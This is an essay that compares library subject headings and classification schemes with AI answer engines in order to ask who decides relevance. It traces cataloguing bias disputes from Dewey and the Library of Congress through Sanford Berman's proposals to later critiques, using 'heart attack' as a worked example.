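# Answer engines as classification systems: what library cataloguing disputes show about who decides relevance

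## How catalogues, search engines and answer engines sort documents

A library catalogue lists what a library holds so that readers can find a work by author, title or subject. Sorting works by subject takes judgment. A cataloguer looks through a book, decides what it is about and files it under a category that someone set beforehand. Librarians and readers have argued for more than a century about how those categories are worded and what belongs in them.

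An answer engine is a system that retrieves documents for a query and writes one answer from them, usually with citations. Examples include Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT search and Perplexity. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Both totals include people who use the products for purposes other than search. The nearest figure for search alone is for Google's AI Mode, which answers questions inside Google Search and had more than one billion monthly users by July 2026 (Free Press Journal, *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*).

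Catalogues and answer engines both put some documents in front of a reader and leave others out. A catalogue's category has a name, a record and an institution responsible for it, so anyone who thinks it is wrong can point to it and ask for a change. An answer engine's categories are visible only in what it returns, and it is unclear whether people can dispute them as they have disputed library headings. The comparison is also open to doubt because much of the sorting inside an answer engine consists of scores on a continuous scale, and a score of 0.83 may not be a category.

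It helps to follow one query through each kind of system. "Heart attack" will do, since nobody campaigns about it.

### The catalogue

Writers use several names for a heart attack, so a catalogue that relied on titles would scatter the books about it. Librarians solve this with subject headings. H.W. Wilson, which publishes a list of headings for smaller libraries, defines a subject heading as the one uniform word or phrase that expresses a topic in the catalogue. Every work on the topic goes under that phrase, whatever term its author used.

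In the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH), the list of authorised headings that libraries in many countries use, the heading for heart attacks is "Myocardial infarction". The University of Barcelona's *Myocardial infarction* record, part of the university's own subject vocabulary, gives this as the LCSH form, checked in March 2009. Open Library reproduces the Library of Congress record for Edward K. Chung's 1982 book *Heart attack*, which lists the book under "Myocardial infarction", a term that a reader looking for the words in its title may not know.

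A cross-reference links a word that is not authorised to the heading that librarians use instead. (Links between related headings are also called cross-references.) MeSH, the US National Library of Medicine's vocabulary for medical literature, has a cross-reference from "Heart Attack" to "Myocardial Infarction". The library's *Myocardial Infarction MeSH Descriptor Data 2026* (2026) lists "Heart Attack" as one of three entry terms for the heading, along with "Cardiovascular Stroke" and "Myocardial Infarct". The record's scope note, a short text on what the heading covers, limits the heading to the death of heart muscle after something blocks the heart's blood supply. That excludes cardiac arrest, which many people confuse with a heart attack.

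Headings also form a hierarchy, in which a broader term names a larger topic that includes the current one and a narrower term names a smaller topic within it. The LCSH record for *Arrhythmia*, a neighbouring topic, has two broader terms ("Heart beat" and "Heart--Diseases") and nine narrower ones, including "Bradycardia" and "Tachycardia". It also lists six unauthorised variants, such as "Irregular heart beats", that direct the reader to the heading. MeSH places "Myocardial Infarction" at four points in its tree, two among the cardiovascular diseases and two among general disease processes, so a searcher can reach it through either group.

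A book can have several headings, but a printed copy can stand in only one place, which is set by a classification scheme, an ordered set of classes. Chung's record has numbers from two schemes. Its Dewey Decimal Classification number is 616.12, in which each added digit narrows the subject: 616 is for diseases, 616.1 for those of the heart and blood vessels, and 616.12 for those of the heart. Its number in the Library of Congress's scheme is RC685.I6. That scheme puts works on arrhythmia at RC685.A65 and coronary heart disease at RC685.C6, so particular heart conditions stand side by side in roughly alphabetical order.

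### Who picks the word

Someone has to choose a name even for a topic as uncontroversial as this, and institutions choose differently. ICPSR, a social science data archive at the University of Michigan, makes the opposite choice from LCSH, presumably because it expects fewer cardiologists among its users. Its thesaurus uses "heart attack" as the preferred term. The entry for *acute myocardial infarction* notes that this is the medical name for the event and redirects the searcher to "heart attack".

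"Coronary thrombosis" is a less clear-cut case. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body, listed it as a synonym for heart attack on its page *Other Names for Heart Attack*, archived in 2004. In LCSH it is a variant of "Coronary heart disease", according to the Library of Congress record. Both choices are defensible, since a clot in a coronary artery usually causes the heart attack and coronary disease usually causes the clot. But a reader who follows the LCSH reference is sent to books about the long-term illness, which are shelved a short distance from those about heart attacks.

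That reader can at least find out what happened. The heading has a permanent public identifier, a visible list of variants and a dated history. The Library created the record in February 1986 and revised it in October 1988. The MeSH history shows that its heading was "Myocardial Infarct" from 1963 to 1978 and took its present form in 1979.

Critics of a heading can also appeal to rules. Under the Library of Congress's *Subject Cataloging Manual* (2007), a proposed heading should reflect the terms used in current literature on the topic and the style of existing headings, and the cataloguer has to list the sources consulted. Behind this is what librarians call literary warrant, the principle that a heading needs published works to justify it. Someone who dislikes a heading can therefore challenge it by collecting recent books that use a different word.

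The Library of Congress publishes proposed subject headings before it adopts them. Its tentative list for February 2025 opens with a warning that the headings are not yet approved, followed by an email address and a deadline for comments. The letter C marks proposals from outside libraries, which submit them through the Subject Authority Cooperative Program (SACO). *Basic Subject Cataloging Using LCSH*, a training manual from ALCTS and PCC, invites institutions that want to contribute new or changed headings to look into membership. One outside proposal in February 2025 was for Abū Saʻd Island in Saudi Arabia, with five variant spellings.

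Decisions are just as visible. On the Library of Congress's approved list for June 2024, the heading "Alphabet" lost two broader terms, "Hieroglyphics" and "Transliteration", and gained "Writing systems". The list links to a summary of the editorial meeting's decisions. Even for a change this minor, anyone can find the month it was made and the office that made it.

### The search engine

A web search engine does not use headings. It fetches pages in advance and builds an index that lists the pages containing each word, much like the index at the back of a book. When someone types "heart attack", the engine looks up the words, scores the matching pages and shows them in order. *Answer Engines Redefine Search*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the user then sifts through the links, visits sites and puts an answer together. Ryen White, a vice president at Microsoft Research, told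 the magazine that the usual list of ten or so links suits the limits of human attention.

The score stands in for a relevance judgment, which is a decision by a person or a model on how well a document answers a query. The cataloguer judged Chung's book once, when it arrived, on behalf of every later reader, whereas a search engine makes a new estimate for each query. Nobody files a page under "heart attack", so there is no entry to look up and no variant to add. But the user can see the list, and anyone who distrusts the ranking can scroll down to the eleventh or fortieth result.

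### The answer engine

An answer engine also removes most of that list. *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes the core process. A retriever, the part of the system that picks candidate documents from the index, finds sources likely to contain parts of an answer. The system puts those sources into a prompt with the user's query and instructs a large language model (LLM) to write a self-contained answer from them. It then adds citations linking each statement to its sources. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

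The retriever can be an ordinary search engine, but many retrievers compare meanings instead of words. A model converts the query and every document into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and the retriever selects the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. A search for "heart attack" can then find a page that mentions only "myocardial infarction". Cross-references in a library catalogue also connect such terms, but vector retrieval has no record where someone can read the link.

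Search systems commonly add one step before the retriever and another after it. *When Search Starts Answering* (Kong, 2026), an opinion piece about AI tools in library search such as Primo Research Assistant, describes systems that translate a user's question into a search strategy before searching, then re-rank the results. The re-ranking is done by a reranker, a model trained on examples graded by people or other models to reorder documents by estimated relevance. It usually processes the query and a document together, which takes more computing than comparing vectors, so engineers run it only on the retriever's shortlist.

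The query "heart attack" doesn't state the searcher's purpose, so the system might rewrite it as "heart attack symptoms and emergency treatment". That is a sensible guess, but it leaves out anyone who wanted the history of bypass surgery. Suppose the retriever then returns 100 passages, the reranker puts them in order, the top eight fit in the prompt, and the answer cites four. (The numbers are made up, but the narrowing is typical.) The reader sees the four cited sources, but not the 92 passages that never reached the prompt and usually not the rewritten query. Kong's complaint is that a smooth answer hides which materials the system left out and how it ranked the rest.

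Part of an answer may not come from the retrieved documents. LLMs absorb information during training, and Venkit and colleagues cite earlier research that had only limited success in making a model stick to the documents in its prompt. They describe an answer engine as a combination of two opaque systems, a search engine and a generative model. Pew Research Center research cited in Communications of the ACM found that only 1% of Google users who encountered an AI Overview clicked a link inside it.

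On Google, a trigger rule first determines whether a query gets an AI answer at all. The marketing platform Semrush found AI Overviews on nearly 20% of Google queries in May 2025, up from 6% that January, with especially sharp growth in health, travel and science. The same query could therefore have produced a list of links in one month and a written answer in another. The boundary between the two has since become harder to see. *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search as merging into one product. The terms "search engine" and "answer engine" now better describe two ways of handling a query than two sets of companies.

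### Whether a score can be a category

A book either has the heading "Myocardial infarction" or it doesn't, whereas a reranker gives each document *d* a score *s*(*q*, *d*) for the query *q*, and the score changes if the user types "heart attack in women" instead. On this view, the engine measures documents but never classifies them. A critic looking for the offending category will find only a score, which changes from day to day.

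The engine still has to use the score to decide whether to include each document. A prompt has limited room, so the system keeps only the top few documents or those that score at or above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, a page at 0.81 can shape the answer and a nearly identical page at 0.79 cannot. Larger prompts may make this cutoff less strict. White points out that an LLM could work through thousands or even millions of documents without needing them ranked. But a three-paragraph answer would still draw on only a few of them, so the selection would happen during writing, where there may not be a score to inspect.

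So there is a class of sorts, though it has no name. This is still a much weaker form of classification than a subject heading, which puts the same book in the same place for every reader, often for decades. For the comparison to hold, someone would have to show that an answer engine sorts *kinds* of documents consistently. They might find, for example, that it keeps leaving out patients' own accounts or pages from small clinics across many health queries, even when users reword the question or ask it again. If the selection changed at random from one attempt to the next, users would have good reason to complain, but their complaint would be about reliability rather than classification.

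The source of the pattern would also matter. Some choices in the pipeline are ones that people make and could write down, such as a trigger rule, a list of favoured sites or the instructions to a model that grades documents. These look much like cataloguing policy, and a company could publish them and take objections. An unintended pattern that the model picked up from its training data is harder to compare with cataloguing policy. The company could probably still correct it, but anyone objecting would first have to show that it existed, most likely by running hundreds of queries, whereas a person who objects to a subject heading can start by looking it up.

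## 1876–1965: the first library schemes and the reader they assumed

Understanding why a subject heading has its wording or its place requires knowing some history. Most American libraries use schemes that were first made for a few collections, with particular readers in mind.

### Where the schemes came from

Melvil Dewey devised his classification as a student at Amherst College in Massachusetts, and the college library adopted it in 1873. He published it in 1876 as *A Classification and Subject Index for Cataloguing and Arranging the Books*. He split the library into nine classes, each class into nine divisions and each division into nine sections, with one digit for each step and a zero for general works. Most libraries at the time numbered a book by the shelf it stood on and had to renumber it when it moved. Dewey's numbers recorded only the order of subjects, so librarians could move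 books without relabelling them.

Dewey called the division of every subject into exactly nine parts "absurd" in theory but defended it as convenient, and he did not think he had found the true structure of knowledge. His rule was to put each book where it would be most useful to a student of its subject. Nearly every member of the Amherst faculty advised him. According to *The Dewey Decimal Classification needs you!*, a post by the scheme's current publisher, OCLC, he based the scheme primarily on Amherst's collection, which leaned heavily towards Western classics. In *Re-Sorting the Shelves*, his biographer Wayne Wiegand described the Amherst campus of the early 1870s to Schwartz as white, Protestant and dominated by men.

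Charles Ammi Cutter, whom Dewey thanked for his criticism, was the librarian of the Boston Athenæum, a private membership library. His *Rules for a Printed Dictionary Catalogue* also came out in 1876. A dictionary catalogue files authors, titles and subjects in one alphabet, so a reader can look up a word without learning any numbers. Cutter told cataloguers to use the most specific word for a book's subject, so that a book about cats goes under "Cats", not "Zoology". He also wanted them to put the public's convenience before their own.

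According to the encyclopedia article *Dewey Decimal Classification (DDC)*, the Library of Congress asked Dewey in 1899 for permission to use and revise his scheme, and he refused. Two of the Library's staff, James Hanson and Charles Martel, then built the Library of Congress Classification. Howard and Knowlton (2018), in *Browsing through Bias*, note that Hanson and Martel drew on a classification by Cutter and that their classes resemble the university departments of the day. The first list of the Library's subject headings came out in 1909. Knowlton (2005), in *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies*, gives its title as *Subject Headings Used in the Dictionary Catalogues of the Library of Congress*. As the title indicates, the headings were the words that one library's cataloguers used for its own books.

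### Who "the reader" was

In 1951, David Haykin, who ran the Library of Congress's subject cataloguing division, stated the principle behind its headings. He wrote that a heading "should be that which the reader will seek in the catalog", as far as cataloguers know or can presume what that is.

Cataloguers can't apply Haykin's principle, reasonable as it sounds, until someone decides who the reader is. A cardiologist and a patient may look under different names for a heart attack, but a cross-reference solves that with one extra step. It helps less when the heading names a group of people that includes the reader, because she still finds the books under a name she may consider wrong or insulting. Haykin's wording also let cataloguers presume what readers wanted without asking them.

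Joan Marshall, a critic whom Knowlton quotes, wrote in 1977 that "the reader" had turned out to be American or Western European, Christian, white, heterosexual and male. Haykin's sentence does not mention these traits, so the evidence for them has to come from the entries.

### Five ways a scheme embeds a view

The entries suggest what reader a scheme assumed by how it names subjects, where it places them in the hierarchy, how much space it gives them, and which ones it leaves unmarked, scatters or omits.

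Assumptions about the reader are easiest to spot in names. Dewey's class 297 was "Mohammedanism", and the Library of Congress used the same word as a heading. Muslims call their religion Islam, and many object to the older term because it suggests that they worship Muhammad. But a Protestant student in 1876 would probably have looked under "Mohammedanism", so Haykin's principle would have supported it. The librarian Sanford Berman attacked this heading, among others, in 1971.

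A subject's place in a scheme can be contentious even when its name is neutral. Dewey put Mormonism at 298, among the "Non-Christian Religions", though Mormons consider themselves Christians. He put Unitarians, who reject the Trinity, at 288, among the "Christian Sects". An Amherst librarian who shelved a Mormon book was therefore taking a side in a theological dispute, perhaps unknowingly. In the Library of Congress Classification, the main numbers for homosexuality come shortly after "Sexual deviations", in a subclass called "The Family. Marriage. Women".

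Dewey's 1876 schedule gives the 70 numbers from 220 to 289 to the Bible and Christianity, and the ten from 290 to 299 to every other religion. The remaining 20 numbers in the class cover theology in general and natural theology. (Schwartz says Christianity has nine-tenths of the class, which is right only if those 20 count as Christian.) Baptism, Sunday schools and revivals each have their own number, while Buddhism shares 294 with "Brahmanism", Dewey's name for Hinduism. Judaism has only 296, although four of the 70 numbers are for the Old Testament, most of which is also Jewish scripture. The outline is much the same today. *200s*, Fulton County Library System's guide for library users, still lists the Bible and Christianity from 220 to the 280s and "Other religions" from 290.

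A count of Dewey's numbers may not show how important he thought each subject was. He gave one number to chess and one to the history of England, and presumably didn't think they mattered equally. He also let librarians add digits to any number, so they can sort books on Buddhism as finely as they like. But books on non-Christian religions get longer numbers and sit at the end of the religion class, under a label that describes these religions as not Christian. A scheme that assumes a different reader can divide the numbers differently. *Suggesting an Option for DDC Class Religion (200)* (Oh and Yeo, 2001) proposed that Korean libraries fit Christianity into 220 and give 230 to Buddhism and 240 to other religions of Asian origin.

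Some headings look general but refer to one group. Dewey's 271, "Religious orders", belongs to the history of the Christian church, so a book on Buddhist monks would go elsewhere. The Library of Congress had a heading "Heresies and heretics" that named no religion, and Berman proposed adding "Christian". Knowlton checked the headings as they stood in 2003 and found that leaving out "Christian" was one of the main remaining biases. Other groups can be the default too. Dewey's education division has a section called "Female" but none called "Male", and the Library of Congress Classification has an entry for Black dolls but no equivalent for white ones. This makes material on the supposedly normal group hard to find. The librarian Emily Drabinski pointed out to Schwartz that a search for African American women's history works but one for white women's history does not, because cataloguers don't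 record whiteness.

Scattering is harder to see because no single entry is wrong. Howard and Knowlton, both librarians at Princeton University, set out to list every place in the Library of Congress Classification where books for African American studies might be shelved. They searched the full text of the schedules for "Black", "Negro" and "African American", then for related topics such as segregation, jazz and sickle cell anaemia. Where a table allowed cataloguers to extend a number to cover African Americans, Howard and Knowlton worked out the extended number. They added the numbers for a sample of 100 well-known people.

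The main location for African American studies in the Library of Congress Classification is E184–E185, within the history of the Americas, but other books on the subject are spread across the scheme. African American philosophy is at B944.A37, etiquette at BJ1857.A37 and astrology at BF1714.A37. A similar search for LGBTQIA studies found a main location at HQ12–HQ79 and more material in many other parts of the scheme. A student who finds one good book and scans the shelf around it, as librarians often advise, will miss most of the rest. Howard and Knowlton also found gaps, such as the lack of a number for sermons by Black Pentecostalists, although sermons by Black Baptists and Black Methodists have their own numbers.

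Howard and Knowlton's lists show where books can go, but not how many books stand at each number or how often readers give up. Scattering does not prove prejudice either, because any scheme built on academic disciplines splits up topics that cross them. Howard and Knowlton themselves cite a 2002 study in which more than half the books reviewed in leading history journals stood outside the Library's history classes. Gathering everything in one place also has a drawback. E185 holds so many unrelated topics, from rhetoric to humour, that the librarian Jean Cazort called it "the hall-closet of classification". A Black poet's work can be shelved with other poetry or with other books by Black authors, but not with both.

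### Dorothy Porter's numbers

Many libraries of the early twentieth century put books by and about Black people together, in a place that had little to do with their content. Dorothy Porter took charge of Howard University's collection of these books in 1930. When she asked other libraries how they classified such works, she learned that they relied on two Dewey numbers, 326 for slavery and 325.26 for the "Negro Question". The second was a subdivision of the number that Dewey had called "Colonies and Emigration" in 1876.

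In an oral history quoted by Zita Cristina Nunes for the American Historical Association (2018), Porter recalled that many "white libraries" put every book by a Black author under 325, even the poems of James Weldon Johnson. She thought this was "stupid". Librarians were partly at fault for how they used the scheme, since Dewey's rule was to class a book by its subject and he had provided numbers for poetry.

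Four Howard librarians, Lula Allen, Edith Brown, Lula Conner and Rosa Hershaw, had already started on a better arrangement. Porter went further and classified works by genre and author, across subjects from art and anthropology to medicine and sports. Because the whole collection was by or about Black people, she could keep it together and still separate poetry from politics.

Accounts differ on how far Porter departed from Dewey's system. Nunes writes that she used her own system instead. The historian Laura Helton told Greene in *African American Print Culture* that Porter rewrote Dewey's decimals without authorisation. Helton's account is probably more exact, because she compared Porter's drafts with the published Dewey tables and traced which numbers had changed.

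Porter's changes applied only to Howard's shelves, so readers elsewhere still faced the standard numbers. People wrote to her from around the world with questions about Black history, and according to Greene's interview, she answered nearly every one with a short reading list. She chose books in print that an ordinary public library might own but that its catalogue would not identify as books about Black life.

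### The case for the schemes

Defenders of these schemes can appeal to literary warrant, since the categories follow the published literature. Milton Ferguson, who edited the 1951 edition of Dewey, wrote that "a number without a book is wasted effort". His successor, Benjamin Custer, made the rule more precise in 1965. If American libraries held more than ten to twenty titles on a topic within a number, that was a reason to subdivide the number. Amherst had many books on theology, as Delfitto (2009) notes, and a librarian there needed a place to shelve them.

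This explains the 70 Christian numbers well, but it explains the other choices less well. A large stock of Protestant sermons is no reason to class Mormons as non-Christians, and a shortage of books can't explain why librarians put Johnson's poems under colonisation. The rule is also somewhat circular, because it counts what libraries have already bought, so a field they neglect will look as if it needs fewer categories. Howard and Knowlton report that libraries often acquire works on African American and LGBTQIA studies more slowly than other material.

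The other defence is that a shared standard saves work. Dewey complained in 1920 that a thousand libraries were each examining and classifying the same new book when a central office could do it once. The Library of Congress became such an office, and other libraries have reused its catalogue records for more than a century. Common records also help libraries lend to one another. Drabinski told Schwartz that when people propose scrapping the schemes, she wonders whether those people have ever built anything.

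Central cataloguing saves libraries work, which also makes a bad category hard to remove. One office's choice reaches thousands of catalogues. A library that disagrees can override it, as Howard did, but then has to check or reclassify each new book itself. Even when the central office corrects a category, libraries have to relabel old books. Dewey therefore promised from the second edition (1885) that existing numbers would keep their meaning. He compared a classification to a set of pigeonholes for filing papers, and thought a man who tore his out every few years to regroup them would seem a little unbalanced.

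Later editors found a drawback in the promise to keep subjects in place. Custer argued in the 1965 edition that a scheme which never moved its subjects would eventually be no more use than shelving books by size, and that some continuing change was "not only desirable but inevitable". He was thinking more of the growth of knowledge than of complaints about bias, but the policy allowed changes for either reason. Even so, according to *Religions in the Dewey classification*, the organisation of the religion class hardly changed between 1876 and the 21st edition, published in 1996.

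## 1966–2013: campaigns to change subject headings and what they achieved

Dewey's religion class barely changed in more than a century, but campaigners had more success with subject headings. Knowlton dates the first professional articles about biased headings to the late 1960s. A few librarians had complained much earlier, and *Critiquing the Machine*, a review that started from about 500 English-language works on bias in cataloguing, includes works from as early as 1933. The best-known attack is Sanford Berman's *Prejudices and Antipathies* (1971), which went through the Library of Congress headings almost item by item.

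### Berman's list

Berman took his title from one of the Library's own headings. He had worked in a university library in Zambia, and he later ran cataloguing at the Hennepin County Library in Minnesota. His book suggests 225 changes. Tignor, in *Prejudices and Antipathies Published*, describes all of them as concerning people, which fits the book's subtitle, although the list also covers napalm and wiretapping. Berman usually named a heading or cross-reference, explained at length what was wrong with it and prescribed a remedy. (A chapter called "Do-It-Yourself" left the remedy to the reader. One of its 14 entries was a link that sent anyone looking up "Chastity" or "Virginity" to "Single people".)

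Some headings were insulting in themselves. "Kafir", which white South Africans used as an insult for Black people, was the Library's name for the Xhosa and their language. Berman proposed "Xhosa", and the Library adopted it. The problem with "Jewish question" was its implication that the presence of Jews needed a solution. The Library could assign the heading to a book of any viewpoint, so a history of antisemitism might be catalogued under an antisemitic phrase. Berman asked the Library to delete it. The Library did so in 1984 and directed readers to "Jews" followed by the name of a place, and to related headings.

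Berman also objected to how headings were linked and subdivided. A reader who looked up "Rogues and vagabonds" found a reference to "Gipsies". Berman wanted the reference removed, and by 2003 it was gone and the heading for the people was "Romanies". "Intelligence levels" had subdivisions for only five groups: Chinese, Javanese, Jews, Negroes and Shilluks, a people of South Sudan. Presumably cataloguers had followed the principle of literary warrant and added each group when a book on its intelligence arrived, but the result was a catalogue in which only these five peoples' intelligence was a topic. Berman asked for many more groups to be added, and the Library later let cataloguers use the subdivision under any ethnic group.

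Berman proposed replacing "Chinese in the U.S." with "Chinese-Americans", and included an instruction to find out what groups call themselves. Librarians call this justification user warrant, meaning that a heading is right if people familiar with the topic use it. It can conflict with literary warrant, which bases headings on the words used in books, since most books on a group may be by outsiders.

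Two critics besides Berman published articles back to back in the journal *Library Resources & Technical Services* in the spring of 1971. A.C. Foskett's *Misogynists All* examined the treatment of women in library classifications, and Thomas Yen-Ran Yeh's *The Treatment of the American Indian in the Library of Congress E-F Schedule* examined the Library's classes for the history of the Americas. Classifications were harder to change than the subject headings Berman criticized, because giving a book a new class number means relabelling and moving it.

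Joan Marshall, the critic who described the assumed reader as white, Christian and male, published the essay *LC Labelling* in 1972. Her *On Equal Terms* (1977) gave cataloguers who agreed with her a thesaurus of non-sexist terms to use. She also wrote that women, non-Christians and others had always existed and should not have needed to "become a force" before anyone corrected the headings.

### The reviewers' objections

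Reviews of Berman's book were mixed. Nancy Musser called it "scholarly, fascinating, upsetting". Seymour Lubetzky, an authority on cataloguing rules, found Berman "emotional, bitter and misplaced" in attaching political significance to a technical question.

Lubetzky had a point about part of the list. Berman wanted a heading for "Massacres, Aerial", a link between "Poor" and "Capitalism", and "United States–Colonies" in place of "United States–Insular possessions". These are political positions, whatever their merits, and the Library had adopted none of them by 2003. But the existing headings weren't neutral either. The catalogue linked "Lynching" to "Criminal justice, Administration of", which makes a mob killing look like part of the legal system. Whoever made that link may have had no political purpose, but it was still a claim about lynching that a cataloguer could not defend on technical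 grounds alone.

Joseph Nitecki argued that the subject catalogue mattered less than Berman thought, because it was "only an auxiliary tool" compared with the more sophisticated subject bibliographies. That was true for a scholar who knew the bibliographies in the field. A schoolchild or a newcomer was more likely to start with the catalogue and less likely to recognise a slanted heading.

Another objection was that biased headings merely reflected biased books, so a cataloguer who used "Yellow peril" was only reporting what authors wrote about. This is the hardest objection to answer because it rests on literary warrant, which critics of a heading also rely on. The usual reply is that a heading covers more than the books that gave rise to it, so a history of racist fears of Asian immigration has to share a heading with books that spread those fears. Berman suggested putting such books under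 headings for relations between East and West, and under "Racism", which would let readers find books on the phenomenon without adopting its vocabulary. The Library deleted the heading "Yellow peril".

### What had changed by 2003

To learn how much of Berman's list the Library had accepted, Knowlton searched for each heading in OCLC's cataloguing database in July 2003 and checked the cross-references in the printed 26th edition of LCSH. He then skimmed every volume of the Library's *Cataloging Service Bulletin* since 1971 to date the changes.

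Of the 225 items, the Library had changed 88 (39%) almost exactly as Berman suggested and 54 (24%) in part, and had left 80 (36%) unchanged. Knowlton doesn't account for the other three. In a letter to Knowlton that year, Berman estimated that the Library had adopted no more than half of his suggestions, which is fair if a partial change counts for less than a full one.

Some of the partial changes were odd. Under "Japanese in the U.S.", the Library had a subdivision "Deportation" for the wartime removal of Japanese Americans to camps. Berman wanted "Mass internment". The Library chose "Evacuation and relocation, 1942-1945", which sounds like a rescue, and kept "internment" only as a cross-reference. Some of the full changes are debatable too. Berman noticed that "Jewish criminals" and "Negro criminals" were the only headings of their kind and proposed that the Library either stop using this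 kind of heading or add other groups. It kept "Jewish criminals" and added eleven more headings, including ones for Catholic, Irish American and Vietnamese American criminals. Knowlton classes this as a change that reflects Berman's suggestion, but notes that there was still no heading for white criminals.

The percentages also depend on how Berman divided up his complaints. "Negroes" and related headings account for six of the 88 successes. At least 20 of the 80 unchanged items are versions of one request, for headings such as "God", "Angels" and "Virgin Birth" to be labelled as Christian. If Berman had made that request only once, the success rate would be considerably higher, though the results would look worse to a Muslim or Jewish reader, who meets the same assumption in every one of those headings.

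None of this shows that Berman caused the changes. Knowlton describes the book as part of a trend in the profession, and has no comparison group of offensive headings that Berman left out. Newspapers and governments were dropping "Negroes" in the same years, and the Library would probably have followed them without him. The long delays also look more like the Library catching up with ordinary English than responding to a critic. "Idiocy", for example, lasted until 1993, 22 years after the book came out. A better test would match each of Berman's headings with a similar one he didn't mention and compare the dates of change. Even that might understate his influence, since librarians who had read him could have campaigned against the other headings too.

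### Why changes took so long

In 1971 a library catalogue was kept in drawers of cards, and a book with three subject headings had a card filed under each. To replace a heading, staff had to find every card that carried it, alter or retype the cards, refile them and correct the cross-references. Every other library that used the Library of Congress headings had to do the same or let its catalogue diverge from the standard. Knowlton reports that many librarians resisted changes for this reason.

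Computers removed much of that work. Knowlton says that the Library computerised its catalogue in 1986, which made headings much simpler to change, and that biased headings then changed faster. His dates support this, with about ten of the dated changes falling between 1971 and 1985 and more than twenty between 1986 and 2003. The dates are incomplete because the *Bulletin* did not publish every change.

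The work of changing headings can't be the whole explanation, however. In the autumn of 1975 the Library replaced "Negroes" with "Afro-Americans" for Americans and "Blacks" for other people, which must have been one of the most laborious changes on the list. Yet "God" still had no qualifier in 2003, 17 years after the computer arrived. Once changes became easier, a heading that stayed the same was more likely to reflect a decision, or at least a lack of interest.

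Pressure from inside the profession also mattered. In 1980, according to Knowlton, the Library convened a subcommittee on racism and sexism in subject analysis, which made recommendations. Five of the changes he dates appeared in the winter of 1982. One of them ended the headings that began "Women as", which had made a woman's profession sound like a role she was playing. The timing suggests that the subcommittee helped, but Knowlton doesn't trace individual changes to it.

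From about 1993, SACO gave other libraries a regular way to propose headings, although the Library kept the final decision. Cataloguers who objected to a heading could now send evidence for a replacement to the office that could adopt it, in the form that office required, instead of having to write a book about it. Knowlton's dates are too sparse to separate the effect of SACO from that of the computer.

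### Categories that people stop noticing

Berman's critics and supporters mostly argued about particular words. Around 2000, scholars began to ask why people find it so hard to see that classifications are human-made.

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classifications from lists of diseases to racial categories, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that people stop noticing a category when it works well. They build forms, software and routines around it, and later users inherit these without learning that anyone had a choice. People notice the category again when it fails, and the first to notice are usually those who don't fit it. This would explain why "Angels" lasted so long. A Christian reader who looks it up finds Christian angels and has no reason to wonder about the heading.

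Bowker and Star's most extreme example is South Africa under apartheid, where a person's official race determined where they could live and whom they could marry. Sandra Laing had white parents and grew up as white. In 1966 officials reclassified her as Coloured because of her appearance, so she legally belonged to a different race from her family. Bowker and Star call this effect "torque", the twisting of a life when its own course and the official category pull in different directions.

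A library heading has nothing like this power. At worst a reader misses a book or feels insulted, and she can go to another library. The claim about visibility in their account applies best to library headings, but they also show that visibility has drawbacks. Nurses in Iowa drew up a classification of nursing tasks so that hospitals would recognise work that nobody recorded, such as comforting a patient. But a hospital that can count a task can also time it and decide that it costs too much. People who ask for a category of their own may therefore want some say in who uses it.

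Hope Olson's *The Power to Name* (2002) traces the problem to the founding texts of library cataloguing. Cutter had told cataloguers to put the public's convenience first. Olson argues that he and Dewey imagined this public as a single group with a common language, which makes everyone who speaks or thinks differently an exception. On this view, better research into what "the reader" wants would not have fixed Haykin's principle, because there is no single reader to study.

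The exceptions also multiplied as the scheme spread. Knowlton, citing Olson, writes that American companies sold catalogue software to libraries around the world and that LCSH came with it. Librarians in Britain and Australia then objected to headings written as if every reader were American. In Knowlton's 2003 check, "Reconstruction" still meant the period after the American Civil War, with no indication of this for foreign readers.

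Olson preferred to make openings in existing schemes rather than replace LCSH with a fairer universal one, which would have limits of its own. In an earlier project she had linked a women's studies thesaurus to Dewey numbers, so that a searcher could start from feminist vocabulary and find where the books were shelved. This approach leaves the old categories in place for everyone who doesn't use the links, but it doesn't require persuading a central office.

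### Whether a correction can be final

Emily Drabinski's *Queering the Catalog* (2013) criticized the reformers' approach. She drew on queer theory, which holds that identities such as "lesbian" depend on their time and place and have no fixed meaning for a cataloguer to capture. If so, Berman's method is flawed because it assumes that a biased heading can be replaced with a correct one, when the replacement will also become wrong in time. Each correction also makes the catalogue look more objective than it is, because readers no longer see anything wrong with it.

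Drabinski concluded that some of the responsibility should move from cataloguers to the librarians who work with readers. These librarians can teach people to read a catalogue as a biased text and question it. A librarian in 2003 could have shown a student the heading "Female offenders" and asked why there was none for male offenders. This is a good lesson, but it reaches only readers who meet a librarian, and many people search from home. It also requires a heading the librarian can point to, which an answer engine doesn't have.

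Knowlton's tables can be used to test the claim that no correction is final. Berman proposed replacing "Idiocy" with "Mental retardation", which the Library adopted in 1993 and Knowlton counts among the full successes. In 2010 the US Congress replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in federal health, education and labour law, because many people by then considered the older term an insult. Berman proposed "Afro-Americans" in 1971 and the Library adopted it in 1975, but by 2003 the heading had become "African Americans". Both reforms were right at the time, and both terms were later replaced, as Drabinski would predict.

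Other corrections have lasted much better. The links from "Sexual perversion" to "Homosexuality" and "Lesbianism" are gone, as is the link from "Rogues and vagabonds" to "Gipsies", and it is hard to imagine critics demanding their return. Names for groups of people seem to become outdated because the groups, or the people around them, keep changing how they speak. Removing a false or degrading link doesn't depend on finding the right word, so it is less likely to need revising. Drabinski's argument is strong for changes of name and fairly weak for the removal of links, and Berman's list contains plenty of both.

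Even where Drabinski is right, corrections aren't necessarily wasted. Replacing the heading "Idiocy" with "Mental retardation" was an improvement for as long as the new term remained acceptable. *Critiquing the Machine* takes a more practical view than Drabinski and treats the schemes as documents that librarians can keep revising. The two positions are compatible if a library budgets for ongoing revision and doesn't expect to finish it.

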